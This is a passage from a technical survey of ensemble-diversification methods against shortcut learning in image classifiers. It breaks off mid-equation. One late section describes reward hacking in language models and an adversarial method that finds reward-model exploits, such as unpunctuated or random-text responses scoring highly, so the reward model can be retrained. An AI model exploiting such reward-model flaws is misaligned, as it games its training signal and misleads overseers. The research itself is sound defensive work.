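In the three tests that used digits, the researchers knew which feature to vary. They colored the borrowed digits randomly because color was the shortcut there, and they kept the 0s and 1s in the joined images because the digit was the shortcut. In frog images without digits, the first model would have had no shortcut for the second to contradict. The researchers also used labeled validation images, in which the shortcut was random, to choose the more accurate of the two models. The borrowed images therefore replaced deployment data for diversification but not for disambiguation, the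 step of choosing between the models.

The tumor result is more encouraging because nobody built those images around a known shortcut. The training, borrowed and test images all came from different hospitals, and D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 88.8%, though the settings were chosen using labeled images from the hospital that supplied the borrowed ones. The best disagreement weight was one millionth. Pagliardini and colleagues recommend small weights when the borrowed images resemble the training images, since the first model is then probably right about many of them and the second can disagree on those only by making mistakes. On Office-Home, the test with no planted shortcut, borrowing artistic pictures gave a single-model accuracy of 51.7%, the same as ordinary training.

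Borrowed images also did little at a larger scale. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, trained ensembles of five on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 classes. For disagreement they borrowed either ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, or ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. With D-BAT's loss, the choice made almost no difference to accuracy. On mildly corrupted photographs, the five members gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, compared with 1.09 for a plain ensemble, so the loss had hardly diversified them. (They trained all the members at once on frozen features, which isn't how Pagliardini and colleagues recommend using D-BAT.)

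Ensembles trained with the DivDis loss were less accurate on ImageNet-R when their members disagreed on ImageNet-R itself (41.8%) than when they disagreed on images borrowed from ImageNet-A (45.2%). A single ordinary model got 44.7%. When there is no one dominant shortcut to break, training members to disagree on the test images may mostly teach some of them wrong answers.

### What an alteration can break

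Designers who have no suitable images to borrow can alter the training images instead. Each kind of alteration breaks some of the links between features and keeps the rest. The table shows which links each one breaks in images of cows on grass and camels on sand.

| Alteration | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Fine detail in the animal and the ground | The coarse colors and layout of both |
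| Random crop | Whatever falls outside the frame | The pairing of any animal and ground still visible |
| Color change | The green of the grass and the yellow of the sand, along with the animal's color | Shapes and textures |
| Patch shuffling | Large shapes, including the animal's outline | Small patches of grass or sand |
| Masking | Whatever the mask covers | Everything else |
| Background swap | The pairing of animal and ground | Any other shortcut, such as a photographer's watermark |

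Only the background swap produces an image of a cow on sand. The other alterations remove or weaken a feature, sometimes the wrong one. Patch shuffling, for example, damages the animal more than the grass, so it makes the grass shortcut easier to use. It could suit a case where texture is the intended feature and shape is the shortcut. A mask could hide the ground, but someone has to choose to put it there.

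The designers must therefore know the shortcut, or be lucky. If they know it, they may not need an ensemble. When they paste a cow onto sand, the picture still shows a cow, so they can keep the label and train an ordinary model on it. Alavi (2026) did this on Waterbirds in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Training on exact background swaps raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%, slightly above the 92.2% of a strong method that uses group labels. When an automatic editor made the swaps, worst-group accuracy reached only 80.0%. Across the datasets Alavi examined, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background type.

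Unlabeled disagreement may have an advantage because it doesn't depend on the edited image keeping its label. Alavi tested what happens when some edits make the label wrong, using bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Of these shortcuts, the edits varied only the background. When 5% of the edits also replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. A disagreement loss would not have taught the model those false labels, so it might tolerate crude edits better. Alavi trained single models and did not test this.

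### One alteration per head

Most real images contain more than one possible shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a dataset called UrbanCars, in which a model has to tell city cars from country cars. In training, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both of these cues do not match the car type.

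| Training method | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Cutout (masks a random square) | 15.8 | 10.4 | 71.4 |
| CutMix (pastes in a patch of another image) | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Random masking changed almost nothing. CutMix made the model less dependent on the object and much more dependent on the background.

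The Last Layer Ensemble, proposed by Li and colleagues, has several heads that share a feature extractor, and it assigns one alteration to each head. On UrbanCars, one head trains on images with the background swapped, another on images with the object swapped, and a third on unaltered images. A separate classifier learns to recognize which alteration an image has had, and its output determines how much weight each head gets. Every head trains on labeled images and no loss pushes the heads apart, so the ensemble's diversity comes from its inputs. Li and colleagues state that the designers must know the number and types of shortcuts but don't need to label the shortcut in each image.

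They also tested the Last Layer Ensemble on ImageNet, where they had found that many training pictures of cartons bear a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 25.4 points. The Last Layer Ensemble's accuracy fell by 6.2 points, and it also relied less on texture and background. A single head trained on all the alterations together did nearly as well on the watermark, with a drop of 6.7 points, but relied more on the background. Keeping separate heads and averaging their outputs gave a drop of 17.8 points, so the classifier that recognizes alterations matters a great deal. The test favors the Last Layer Ensemble because one of its heads was trained on images with the same kind of watermark, whereas it would have no head for a shortcut that nobody had foreseen.

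Some of the evidence that fixing one shortcut worsens another is weak. For example, the texture alteration raised the watermark's effect on the carton class from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet's test set has only about 50 pictures per class, so six points is about three pictures. The CutMix result is much larger, and Alavi has since worked out when such an effect should occur.

In Alavi's simplified linear model, the intended feature has a strength $s_c$ and each shortcut $j$ has a strength $s_j$. The edits "cover" some shortcuts by randomizing them in training, and $U$ is the set left uncovered. For a given group of inputs, let $d_j$ be $1$ if shortcut $j$ points to the right label and $-1$ if it points to the wrong one. The model is right exactly when

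$$s_c + \sum_{j \in U} d_j \, s_j > 0.$$

Suppose the animal has strength 1, the background 2 and a watermark 2.5. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is $1 + 2 - 2.5 = 0.5$, and the model is right only because the background helps. Background swaps remove the background's contribution, so the total becomes $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$ and the model is wrong. When both shortcuts mislead, the total rises from $-3.5$ to $-1.5$, though the model is still wrong. In this additive setup, covering more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group, but it can greatly reduce accuracy on others.

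Deep networks behaved in much the same way. In the bird photographs with a background and a watermark, covering only the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. A harder test used pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a tint or a border. Covering four of them gave no protection against the other four, and lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on images where only those other four were misleading.

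The same problem should affect a disagreement set made from background swaps. If the first member uses the background, a second member can disagree with it by using either the animal or the watermark. Both rules fit the training labels, and the swaps change neither the animal nor the watermark. Nothing in the loss favors the animal, and simplicity bias may favor the watermark.

### Noise for designers who don't know the shortcut

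If foreseeing the shortcut is the difficulty, one response is to ask for disagreement everywhere. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, drew their disagreement set uniformly from the whole space of possible inputs. Their models predict a number instead of a class, and training minimizes

$$L_{\text{in}} - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x)\right],$$

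where $L_{\text{in}}$ is the average loss on the training data, $\sigma^2_{\text{mod}}(x)$ is the variance of the members' predictions on input $x$, and $\gamma$ sets how much diversity counts. $Q$ is the uniform distribution.

They justify this choice with a worst-case argument. Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs and deployment could produce any distribution over them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the deployment distribution to $Q$ is greatest when deployment always produces the input that $Q$ makes least likely. If $Q$ is uniform, that worst case is $\log N$. Any other $Q$ gives some input a probability below $1/N$, which makes the worst case larger.

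The argument is useful when $N$ is small. In one test, the inputs were DNA sequences of eight bases. There are only about 32,000 of these if each sequence and its reverse complement count as one, so uniform sampling can draw every sequence that deployment could contain. On the sequences that bind most strongly to a protein, which were left out of the training data, the method's loss averaged 0.715, compared with 0.749 for a plain ensemble, and it was lower for 26 of 38 proteins.

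Photographs are different because almost every possible grid of pixels looks like static, so uniform sampling will never produce a cow on sand in practice. Uniform sampling still helped on a task with no planted shortcut. Jain and colleagues trained four networks to estimate age from 2,000 pictures of men and tested them on the oldest tenth of people, whom they had left out of training. The loss, which depends on both accuracy and suitable uncertainty, was 1.129 with uniform inputs, 1.263 with disagreement on the training images and 1.310 for a plain ensemble.

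Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, adapted the idea to classification. Each training step generates a batch of images whose pixels are pure random noise. For each noise image, they take each member's raw scores for the classes, scale them to length one and collect them as the columns of a matrix $\tilde{Y}$. Training then maximizes

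$$\log \det\left(\tilde{Y}^{\top} \tilde{Y}\right).$$

For two members whose score vectors have cosine similarity $c$, this is $\log(1 - c^2)$. It reaches its maximum of zero when the vectors are at right angles and falls without limit as they line up. The members so learn to give unrelated answers to static while fitting the labels on real images.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ensemble of five models kept almost the same accuracy on clean images, 93.3% compared with 93.6%. Its accuracy on the most heavily corrupted images rose from 54.3% to 57.9%. Two kinds of ensemble that need less computation, because their members share many weights, improved by 2.2 and 3.3 points.

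Neither paper tested whether noise separates a shortcut from an intended feature, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. A corrupted photograph of a cow still shows the same animal on the same ground, so these tests never include a case where the animal and the background point to different labels. The borrowed frog images at least had digits attached, but static contains neither an animal nor a background. Any network can tell static from a photograph, so two ensemble members can disagree on all of the static and still both use the background on every photograph.

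### Disagreeing on hard training images

Rubinstein and colleagues proposed a method that needs no extra images at all. Scalable Ensemble Diversification, or SED, pushes members apart on the training images that the ensemble finds hard. For each image $n$ in a training batch $B$, it computes a weight

$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \ell_b\right)^2},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy loss of the members' averaged prediction on that image. The top of the fraction gives harder images more weight. The bottom keeps all the weights low early in training, when nearly every image is hard. If the average loss is 2, an image with a loss of 4 gets a weight of 1. Later, when the average has fallen to 0.2, an image with a loss of 1 gets a weight of 25 and an easy image with a loss of 0.05 gets 1.25.

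With $N$ images and $M$ members, the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \frac{\lambda}{N M (M-1)} \sum_{n} \sum_{m<l} w_n \, \mathcal{A}_{x_n}(h_m, h_l),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}$ is the ordinary loss on the labels, $\mathcal{A}$ is D-BAT's agreement loss and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Training treats the weights as constants. Otherwise, the members could shrink them by doing worse on the whole batch.

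Comparing every pair of members becomes slow as the ensemble grows, since 50 members make 1,225 pairs. SED therefore compares one random pair for each batch. With five members, this cut the time for one pass through ImageNet from 585 seconds to 53. The method also trains only the last two layers of each member and freezes the rest of a large pretrained network.

The table shows accuracy when the members' predictions are averaged. The baseline is a plain ensemble whose members differ in training settings such as the learning rate.

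| Ensemble | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| Five members, varied settings | 39.9% | 46.5% |
| Five members, SED | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| Fifty members, varied settings | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Fifty members, SED | 50.6% | 53.8% |

These gains are sizable, but disambiguation requires one good member, not a good average. Rubinstein and colleagues also measured "oracle selection", which uses the test labels to pick the best member for each test set. By this measure, the best of five members with varied settings reached 38.5% on ImageNet-A and 45.4% on ImageNet-R, barely above a single model. SED did about as well as this varied-settings ensemble, which beat the D-BAT loss (36.6% and 44.3%) and DivDis (35.8% and 40.8%). So there is little sign that any SED member had found a much better rule.

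It is also unclear how much the hard images contributed. When SED compared all the pairs in every batch, its averaged accuracy fell to 37.6% on ImageNet-A and 44.9% on ImageNet-R, about the same as a single model's. Rubinstein and colleagues observed that random pairing sometimes produced diversity even without the disagreement loss. With a smaller pretrained network, SED did no better than a plain ensemble on either test set.

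Strong disagreement on labeled images can also greatly reduce accuracy. To detect corrupted photographs, Rubinstein and colleagues used a version of SED whose five members gave five different answers to essentially every ImageNet validation image. At most one member can be right in that case, and the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 1.0%, compared with about 85% for a plain ensemble. This ensemble detected corruption better than the others, scoring 0.894 on the heaviest corruption, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best plain ensemble scored 0.861. A milder version of SED, tuned to detect unfamiliar objects, had an accuracy of 82.9%.

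SED looks better on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is known. The best of four members reached a worst-group accuracy of about 83%, compared with 76.5% for a plain ensemble, 78.3% for D-BAT's loss and 87.2% for DivDis. D-BAT's loss and DivDis used the validation images for disagreement, while SED used only training images. But ordinary Waterbirds still includes 240 training images with mismatched backgrounds. A model that relies on the background will get many of these wrong, so they will have a high loss and a large weight. The hard examples therefore include the mixed-feature inputs that disagreement training needs.

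If the shortcut predicts the label on every image, there are no such images to find. A cow on grass may still be hard to classify because the photograph is dark, the cow is half hidden or the label is wrong. But the animal rule and the background rule give the same answer on it, so disagreement there can't separate them. At best, the shortcut might be faint in a hard example, for instance because a large cow hides most of the grass. A member that uses the background would then have low confidence, and training on the label might push it somewhat towards using the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues make a similar objection to two earlier methods that give extra weight to examples a first model gets wrong. When the shortcut predicts every label, the first model makes no mistakes for the second to learn from. Running SED on Waterbirds-CC, which leaves out the 240 exceptions, would show how much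 SED depends on them.

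## Can disagreement points be found by adversarial search?

Designers can change an image step by step until two ensemble members give different answers, instead of looking for exceptions among the training images. They don't have to identify the shortcut first. The technique comes from adversarial attacks, which look for small changes to an input that make a classifier misclassify it.

### Searching around a training point

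Pagliardini and colleagues describe a search of this kind as an alternative to collecting a disagreement set. For a training input $x$, it looks for the change $\delta$ that makes two models agree least, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on its size:

$$\delta^{\star} \in \underset{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon}{\arg\min} \; \mathcal{A}_{x+\delta}(h_1, h_2),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is D-BAT's agreement loss. The search uses projected gradient descent. Each step works out how the loss responds to every input value, then moves the input a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. If the total change has grown past $\varepsilon$, the step pulls it back to the limit. The second model then trains to disagree with the first on the changed input $x + \delta^{\star}$.

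In a toy problem, both a single vertical line and a more complicated boundary made of horizontal lines separate red points from blue points on a plane. A model trained in the ordinary way learned the vertical line. The second model, trained on points from the adversarial search, learned the more complicated boundary.

The search suits this problem because the plane has only two dimensions and each one is a feature, so moving a point always changes at least one feature. A point that starts among the red ones can end up with the horizontal position of a red point and the vertical position of a blue one, which makes it a mixed-feature input.

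### Why the search fails on images

Pagliardini and colleagues state that the approach does not work for deep networks with complex, high-dimensional inputs. Such networks are known to be sensitive to very small changes, so a change within the limit that makes two of them disagree is nearly always easy to find. The paper gives no measurements, but a linear example shows how large the effect can be.

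A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has three color values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store 256 levels per value, so the smallest change they can record is 1/255. Suppose two linear models each multiply every value by a weight of $+1$ or $-1$ and add up the results to get the log-odds that the picture shows a cow. The models have the same weight on 1,536 of the values and opposite weights on the other 1,536.

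The search can leave the first group alone and change every value in the second group by 1/255, in whichever direction the first model's weight favors. The first model's total then rises by

$$1{,}536 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 6.0,$$

and the second model's total falls by the same amount. If both models had given "cow" a probability of 90%, the first now gives it more than 99.9% and the second about 2%. D-BAT's agreement loss drops from 1.71 to 0.02. To a person, the picture still shows the same cow on the same grass.

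Such a small change can separate the image models mainly because images have so many dimensions. Two models on the plane with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ also differ on half their weights, but a change of 1/255 per value moves their totals apart by less than 0.01. Separating them as far as the image models would mean moving the point six units. In 3,072 dimensions, even models that differ on only a tenth of their weights can be separated that far by a change of 5/255 per value, which is still hard to see.

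Such a change would almost never occur by chance in deployment. If every value changed by 1/255 in a random direction, each total would typically move by about 0.2. The search produces a shift of 6 by choosing the directions of over a thousand tiny changes so that their effects add together, which ordinary camera noise does not do.

This makes the search a poor source of training data. The agreement loss is already close to zero on the inputs it returns, so training on them does little to make the second model learn a new feature. Both models could be using the background, with slightly different weights on its pixels, and the search would still find inputs on which they disagree.

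### From searching to comparing gradients

If the limit on the change shrinks towards zero, there is no need to search at all. A model's response to a tiny change depends only on its input gradient, the list of rates at which its output changes with each input value. Let $u$ be random noise in which every value has variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others. For two models $f$ and $g$ and small $\sigma$,

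$$f(x+u) - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot u, \qquad g(x+u) - g(x) \approx \nabla g(x) \cdot u.$$

The noise averages to zero, so the covariance of the two responses is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\nabla f \cdot u)(u \cdot \nabla g)\right] = \nabla f^{\top}\, \mathbb{E}[u u^{\top}]\, \nabla g = \sigma^2 \, \nabla f(x) \cdot \nabla g(x).$$

The covariance is therefore proportional to the dot product of the gradients and is zero when the gradients are at right angles. The correlation is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them, and for normally distributed noise the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - \cos^2\theta)$.

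Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, turned this into a training method. They call two models locally independent at an input if the small change that most increases one model's output leaves the other's output unchanged. Projected gradient descent could find that change, but running it throughout training is expensive. They instead add a penalty on the squared cosine,

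$$\lambda \sum_{l \neq m} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\cos^2\big(\nabla f_l(x), \nabla f_m(x)\big)\right],$$

to the usual loss on the labels. The method needs no disagreement set, since it compares the gradients at the training inputs themselves.

The method did well on tabular data. Ross and colleagues trained ensembles on the half of each dataset nearest the origin and tested them on the rest. On one of five datasets, the score rose from 0.87 for a plain ensemble to 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gains on the other four were 0.04 or less. When they predicted deaths in intensive care, the score rose from 0.684 to 0.711 with data from 1,000 patient visits but did not improve with data from over a million.

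The intensive care models trained with the penalty also made more sense to doctors. High creatinine in the blood is a sign of kidney failure, but ordinary networks relied on other signs of kidney trouble and associated high creatinine with a somewhat lower risk of death. One of the penalized models associated it with a higher risk, as expected.

Each column in such a table is a named measurement, so models whose gradients point along different columns are using different measurements. An individual pixel has no comparable meaning. The two linear image models above have exactly orthogonal gradients because the 1,536 matching weights cancel the 1,536 opposite ones in the dot product. They would therefore count as perfectly diverse under the penalty, regardless of what they had learned to recognize.

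### What orthogonal gradients miss in pictures

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) used a similar penalty on images, mainly the four-picture collages. All 32 models trained without the penalty relied only on the handwritten digit. Among 96 models trained with it, the best model for each of the other three pictures reached 84.7% accuracy on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on vehicles. The same kind of network reached 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% when only that picture predicted the label.

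Collages are an unusually favorable case because each picture has its own block of pixels, so a model that uses the digit and a model that uses the clothing automatically have orthogonal gradients. On real photographs of people doing six activities in unfamiliar places, the best of 64 models improved only from 64.9% to 67.1%. A penalty on the size of each model's gradient, which doesn't compare models, reached 67.0%.

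The penalty scored 33.4% on Waterbirds-CC, slightly below a plain ensemble. Lee and colleagues used their own implementation with only two members, so this result doesn't rule out better ones from a large collection of models.

Two models can have orthogonal gradients and still learn the same rule. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the ground on the left of a photograph and $x_2$ its brightness on the right, and suppose these are equal in every real photograph. A model that uses $x_1$ and a model that uses $x_2$ have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. These are orthogonal, so the penalty is zero, but both models rely on the background and give the same answer on every real photograph.

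The other example concerns features that share pixels, as the color and shape of a digit do. Let the intended feature $a$ and the shortcut $b$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose the image records them as

$$x_1 = a + b, \qquad x_2 = b.$$

The shortcut rule uses $x_2$ and has gradient $(0, 1)$. The intended rule computes $x_1 - x_2$, so its gradient is $(1, -1)$. The squared cosine between these gradients is 0.5, so the penalty applies to the intended rule even though $a$ and $b$ are separate features. The rule with no penalty uses $x_1$ alone. It fits the training data, where $a = b$, but it weights the two features equally and outputs zero whenever they conflict. D-BAT's loss on mixed-feature inputs would favor the intended rule, because only $a$ contradicts $b$ there.

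*Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) proves that the ideal classifiers for two hidden features with normal distributions do not generally have orthogonal input gradients. Given one of these classifiers, training with the orthogonality penalty therefore may not find the other.

Sharing a network between the models causes a further problem. When Lee and colleagues trained 16 models with shared weights on the collages, accuracy on everything but the digit fell to about 50%. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad point out in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) that a shared network can copy one feature into several internal channels. Each model can then use a different copy, which makes the models' gradients orthogonal even though the models use the same information.

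### Keeping the gradients realistic

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, who also propose a remedy, use the term "data manifold" for the small part of the space of possible pixel grids that natural photographs fill. A gradient that points away from the manifold describes a change that no real photograph would show. Most pixel directions are like this, so there are far more ways to satisfy the penalty than there are useful features. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point, noting that the input space for images can have close to a million dimensions.

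Their method learns an approximate manifold from unlabeled images, for example with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. It then adds a second penalty,

$$\left\| \text{proj}_{\mathcal{M}}\big(x, \nabla f(x)\big) - \nabla f(x) \right\|^2,$$

where $\text{proj}_{\mathcal{M}}$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold $\mathcal{M}$. In the example with the two sides of the ground, real photographs vary only along the direction $(1, 1)$. Both gradients have the same projection onto it, so the two copies of the background rule no longer look diverse.

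The table reports accuracy on the collages, averaged over the four pictures, using the best model in the collection for each picture. If every model in a collection uses only the digit, this average is about 62.5%.

| Training method | Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5% |
| Penalty on the cosine between gradients | 8 | 63.0% |
| Penalty on the cosine between gradients | 1,024 | 71.9% |
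| Penalty on the dot product of gradients | 128 | 79.2% |
| Cosine and manifold penalties | 8 | 76.2% |
| Cosine and manifold penalties, then fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| Trained on data from each test | – | 85.5% |

Each model relied on one or a few isolated pixels without the manifold penalty, but whole pictures appeared in the gradients when the penalty was added. Fine-tuning here means training each model further, without the two penalties, on only the parts of the images that it already uses most.

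Results without the manifold penalty vary considerably between implementations. With eight models and the dot-product penalty, the average is 73.7% in the 2021 paper, 69.2% from Lee and colleagues' figures, and 64.2% in the 2022 paper.

On tumor detection, Teney and colleagues trained 12 simple classifiers on the fixed features of a pretrained network. The best classifier's accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4% with ordinary training, 74.6% with the gradient penalty and 81.6% when they also projected the gradients onto the manifold. They used test labels to pick the best classifier, and different classifiers were best at different hospitals. DivDis, which trains classifiers to disagree on unlabeled images, reached 90.4% on the same benchmark.

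The manifold penalty brings back the original difficulty, because the manifold has to be learned from some set of images. The authors recommend images like those expected in deployment. For the collages, they used the training and test sets together, which covered every combination of the four pictures. A manifold learned only from cows on grass and camels on sand might include the direction that changes animal and ground together but not the one that changes the ground alone.

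### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator trained on a much wider collection of photographs might supply that missing direction. The search would then change the generator's inputs rather than the pixels directly, so every candidate is an image the generator can make.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, do this with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from written prompts. They run it without any randomness after the initial noise, so the finished image depends only on that noise and the numbers that encode the prompt. Starting from a prompt such as "a photograph of a waffle iron", they adjust the noise and the encoding to maximize

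$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the generated image and $p_f$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities that two classifiers give to class $y$. If $f$ recognized the animal and $g$ the ground, the best image for "cow" would be a cow on something other than grass.

In one test, $f$ had been trained to resist adversarial attacks and $g$ was an ordinary classifier. The search produced images of objects that kept their shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. On these images, the ordinary classifier's confidence was zero, while the resistant one's rose. So the search separated shape from texture, even though the two features share the same pixels.

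Another test compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with one based on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The CLIP classifier labeled each picture by comparing it with the class names. The search showed that it labels waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found real photographs of the same things that caused the same mistakes, which hidden traces in the generated images could not explain.

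People use DiG-IN's images to understand how two trained classifiers differ, and neither classifier trains on them. People could also label such images to help choose between ensemble members. The classifiers in these tests already differed. If the search were used to diversify an ensemble, it could reveal or perhaps enlarge a difference between two members, but it could not find one if they had learned the same rule. Suppose both members rely on the ground. They agree with each other on a cow on grass and on a cow on sand, so the difference in confidence is zero for both pictures and nothing steers the search towards the cow on sand. A second member that starts from random weights will differ a little early in training, but whether that would be enough to guide the search is an open question.

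Another obstacle is the amount of computation required, since every step of the search has to trace gradients back through the whole denoising process. The images would also go out of date as the second member changed, whereas designers can sample unguided images from a diffusion model once and reuse them.

### Training on what the search finds

Some methods do train on the inputs they find, but with labels. *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox* (2020) attacks a classifier that predicts the shortcut and adds the altered images to the training data. On digits with colored backgrounds, this improved both accuracy and a measure of bias. The best version trained the shortcut classifier to resist attacks and updated it alongside the main classifier, possibly because a resistant classifier is harder to fool with invisible changes, so the attack has to alter more of the actual color. But designers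 need to know the shortcut before they can train a classifier to predict it.

*BiasAdv* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) avoids that requirement. The method attacks a biased model, one that has learned the shortcut, by looking for image changes that alter its answer but not that of a second model meant to be free of the bias. This is very close to searching for disagreement between two ensemble members. The altered images then substitute for the missing examples that break the shortcut. *BiasAdv* reports the best results at the time on four benchmarks, with no labels for the bias.

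That success is hard to reconcile with the failure that Pagliardini and colleagues describe. One difference is that BiasAdv adds its images to existing debiasing methods, so its second model may already have begun to use the intended feature. These methods usually need a few training images that break the shortcut, so BiasAdv's results may not hold for data that contain none.

The most developed example comes from language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, which scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. A language model trained hard against those scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for such mistakes by training a separate language model to write responses on which two reward models disagree. When the target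 model's score $R_1$ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the writer earns

$$R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $R_2$ the score from a second reward model and $\lambda$ a weight that is usually above 1. Below that average, it earns less than it would for any response above it.

One test used a larger reward model as a proxy for human judgment. For all 128 test prompts, the method produced responses that the target model scored above average but the larger model put in about the bottom 5%. An older kind of attack, swapping words for synonyms, never did this. The method also succeeded over 80% of the time against three leading reward models of the period, which gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

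Bukharin and colleagues then retrained the target model after adding about 1,000 pairs to its data, each with an ordinary response as the preferred answer and a response from the search as the rejected one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models could train against the new reward model for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

The search works better here than on pixels partly because the writer produces whole responses, so it can't rely on changes too small to notice. The designers can also reasonably guess which reward model is right, because a response that causes strong disagreement is probably bad. Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with quality, as judged by the larger model, on responses from the search, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. Disagreement about a cow on sand gives no similar clue about whether the animal rule or the background rule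 is the intended one.

This search also cannot find a mistake that both reward models share. Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and a poor response scores 1 on the target model and −2 on the other. The writer's reward is then $1 - 2(-2) = 5$. But if both models wrongly favor padding and score a padded answer at 2, the reward is $2 - 2(2) = -2$, and the writer learns to avoid padding. In the test with the larger reward model, the two smaller ones differed only in the order of their training data, so they were an ordinary ensemble, whose members tend to learn the same shortcut.

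## How can a diffusion model generate feature combinations missing from its training data?

Searching for inputs on which ensemble members disagree fails when both members have learned the same rule. DiffDiv, the method of Scimeca and colleagues, instead trains a diffusion model on the same correlated images as the ensemble, draws new images from it and uses them unfiltered as the disagreement set. DiffDiv can work only if a diffusion model trained solely on images of cows on grass and camels on sand sometimes generates a cow on sand.

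### Training and sampling

Training a diffusion model starts by spoiling a real image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon.$$

The time $t$ runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, pure noise. DiffDiv sets $\alpha_t = \cos(\pi t/2)$ and $\sigma_t = \sin(\pi t/2)$, so that halfway through, image and noise each have a weight of about 0.71. A network with parameters $\theta$ receives the noisy image and the time, and outputs an estimate $\hat{x}_\theta(z_t)$ of the clean image. Training reduces the loss

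$$L_\theta = \left(1 + \frac{\alpha_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}\right) \left\| x - \hat{x}_\theta(z_t) \right\|^2,$$

averaged over many images, noise patterns and times. The factor in front gives more weight to errors on lightly spoiled images. It is 2 at $t = 0.5$ and about 41 at $t = 0.1$.

To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the clean image, the sampler works out what noise that estimate implies, and it then mixes the two again with slightly less noise. To go from time $t$ to an earlier time $s$, it computes

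$$z_s = \alpha_s \hat{x}_\theta(z_t) + \sigma_s \, \frac{z_t - \alpha_t \hat{x}_\theta(z_t)}{\sigma_t}.$$

DiffDiv takes 250 of these steps. It uses no text prompt, so nobody asks for a cow on sand. Any that appear are accidents.

### Why a perfect model would be no use

The squared error is lowest when the network outputs an average of all the training images, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy image. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the weight of image $i$ is

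$$w_i(z) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|z - \alpha_t x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|z - \alpha_t x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}.$$

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes how a sampler that uses these weights ends on an exact copy of a training image. As the emerging picture gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows and pulls the picture more strongly toward it. A network that achieved the lowest possible loss on a finite training set therefore could not produce anything new.

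More generously, a "perfect" model is one that matches the whole population the training images came from. It would generate endless new images of cows, but if every cow in the population stands on grass, every generated cow would too. A mixed-feature image is an error by either standard, and DiffDiv depends on the generator making that error.

A tiny example shows what sort of error is needed. Let an "image" be two numbers, a color and a shape, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the training data contain only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The best possible denoiser gives the same estimate for both numbers,

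$$\hat{x}_1 = \hat{x}_2 = \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha_t (z_1 + z_2)}{\sigma_t^2}\right),$$

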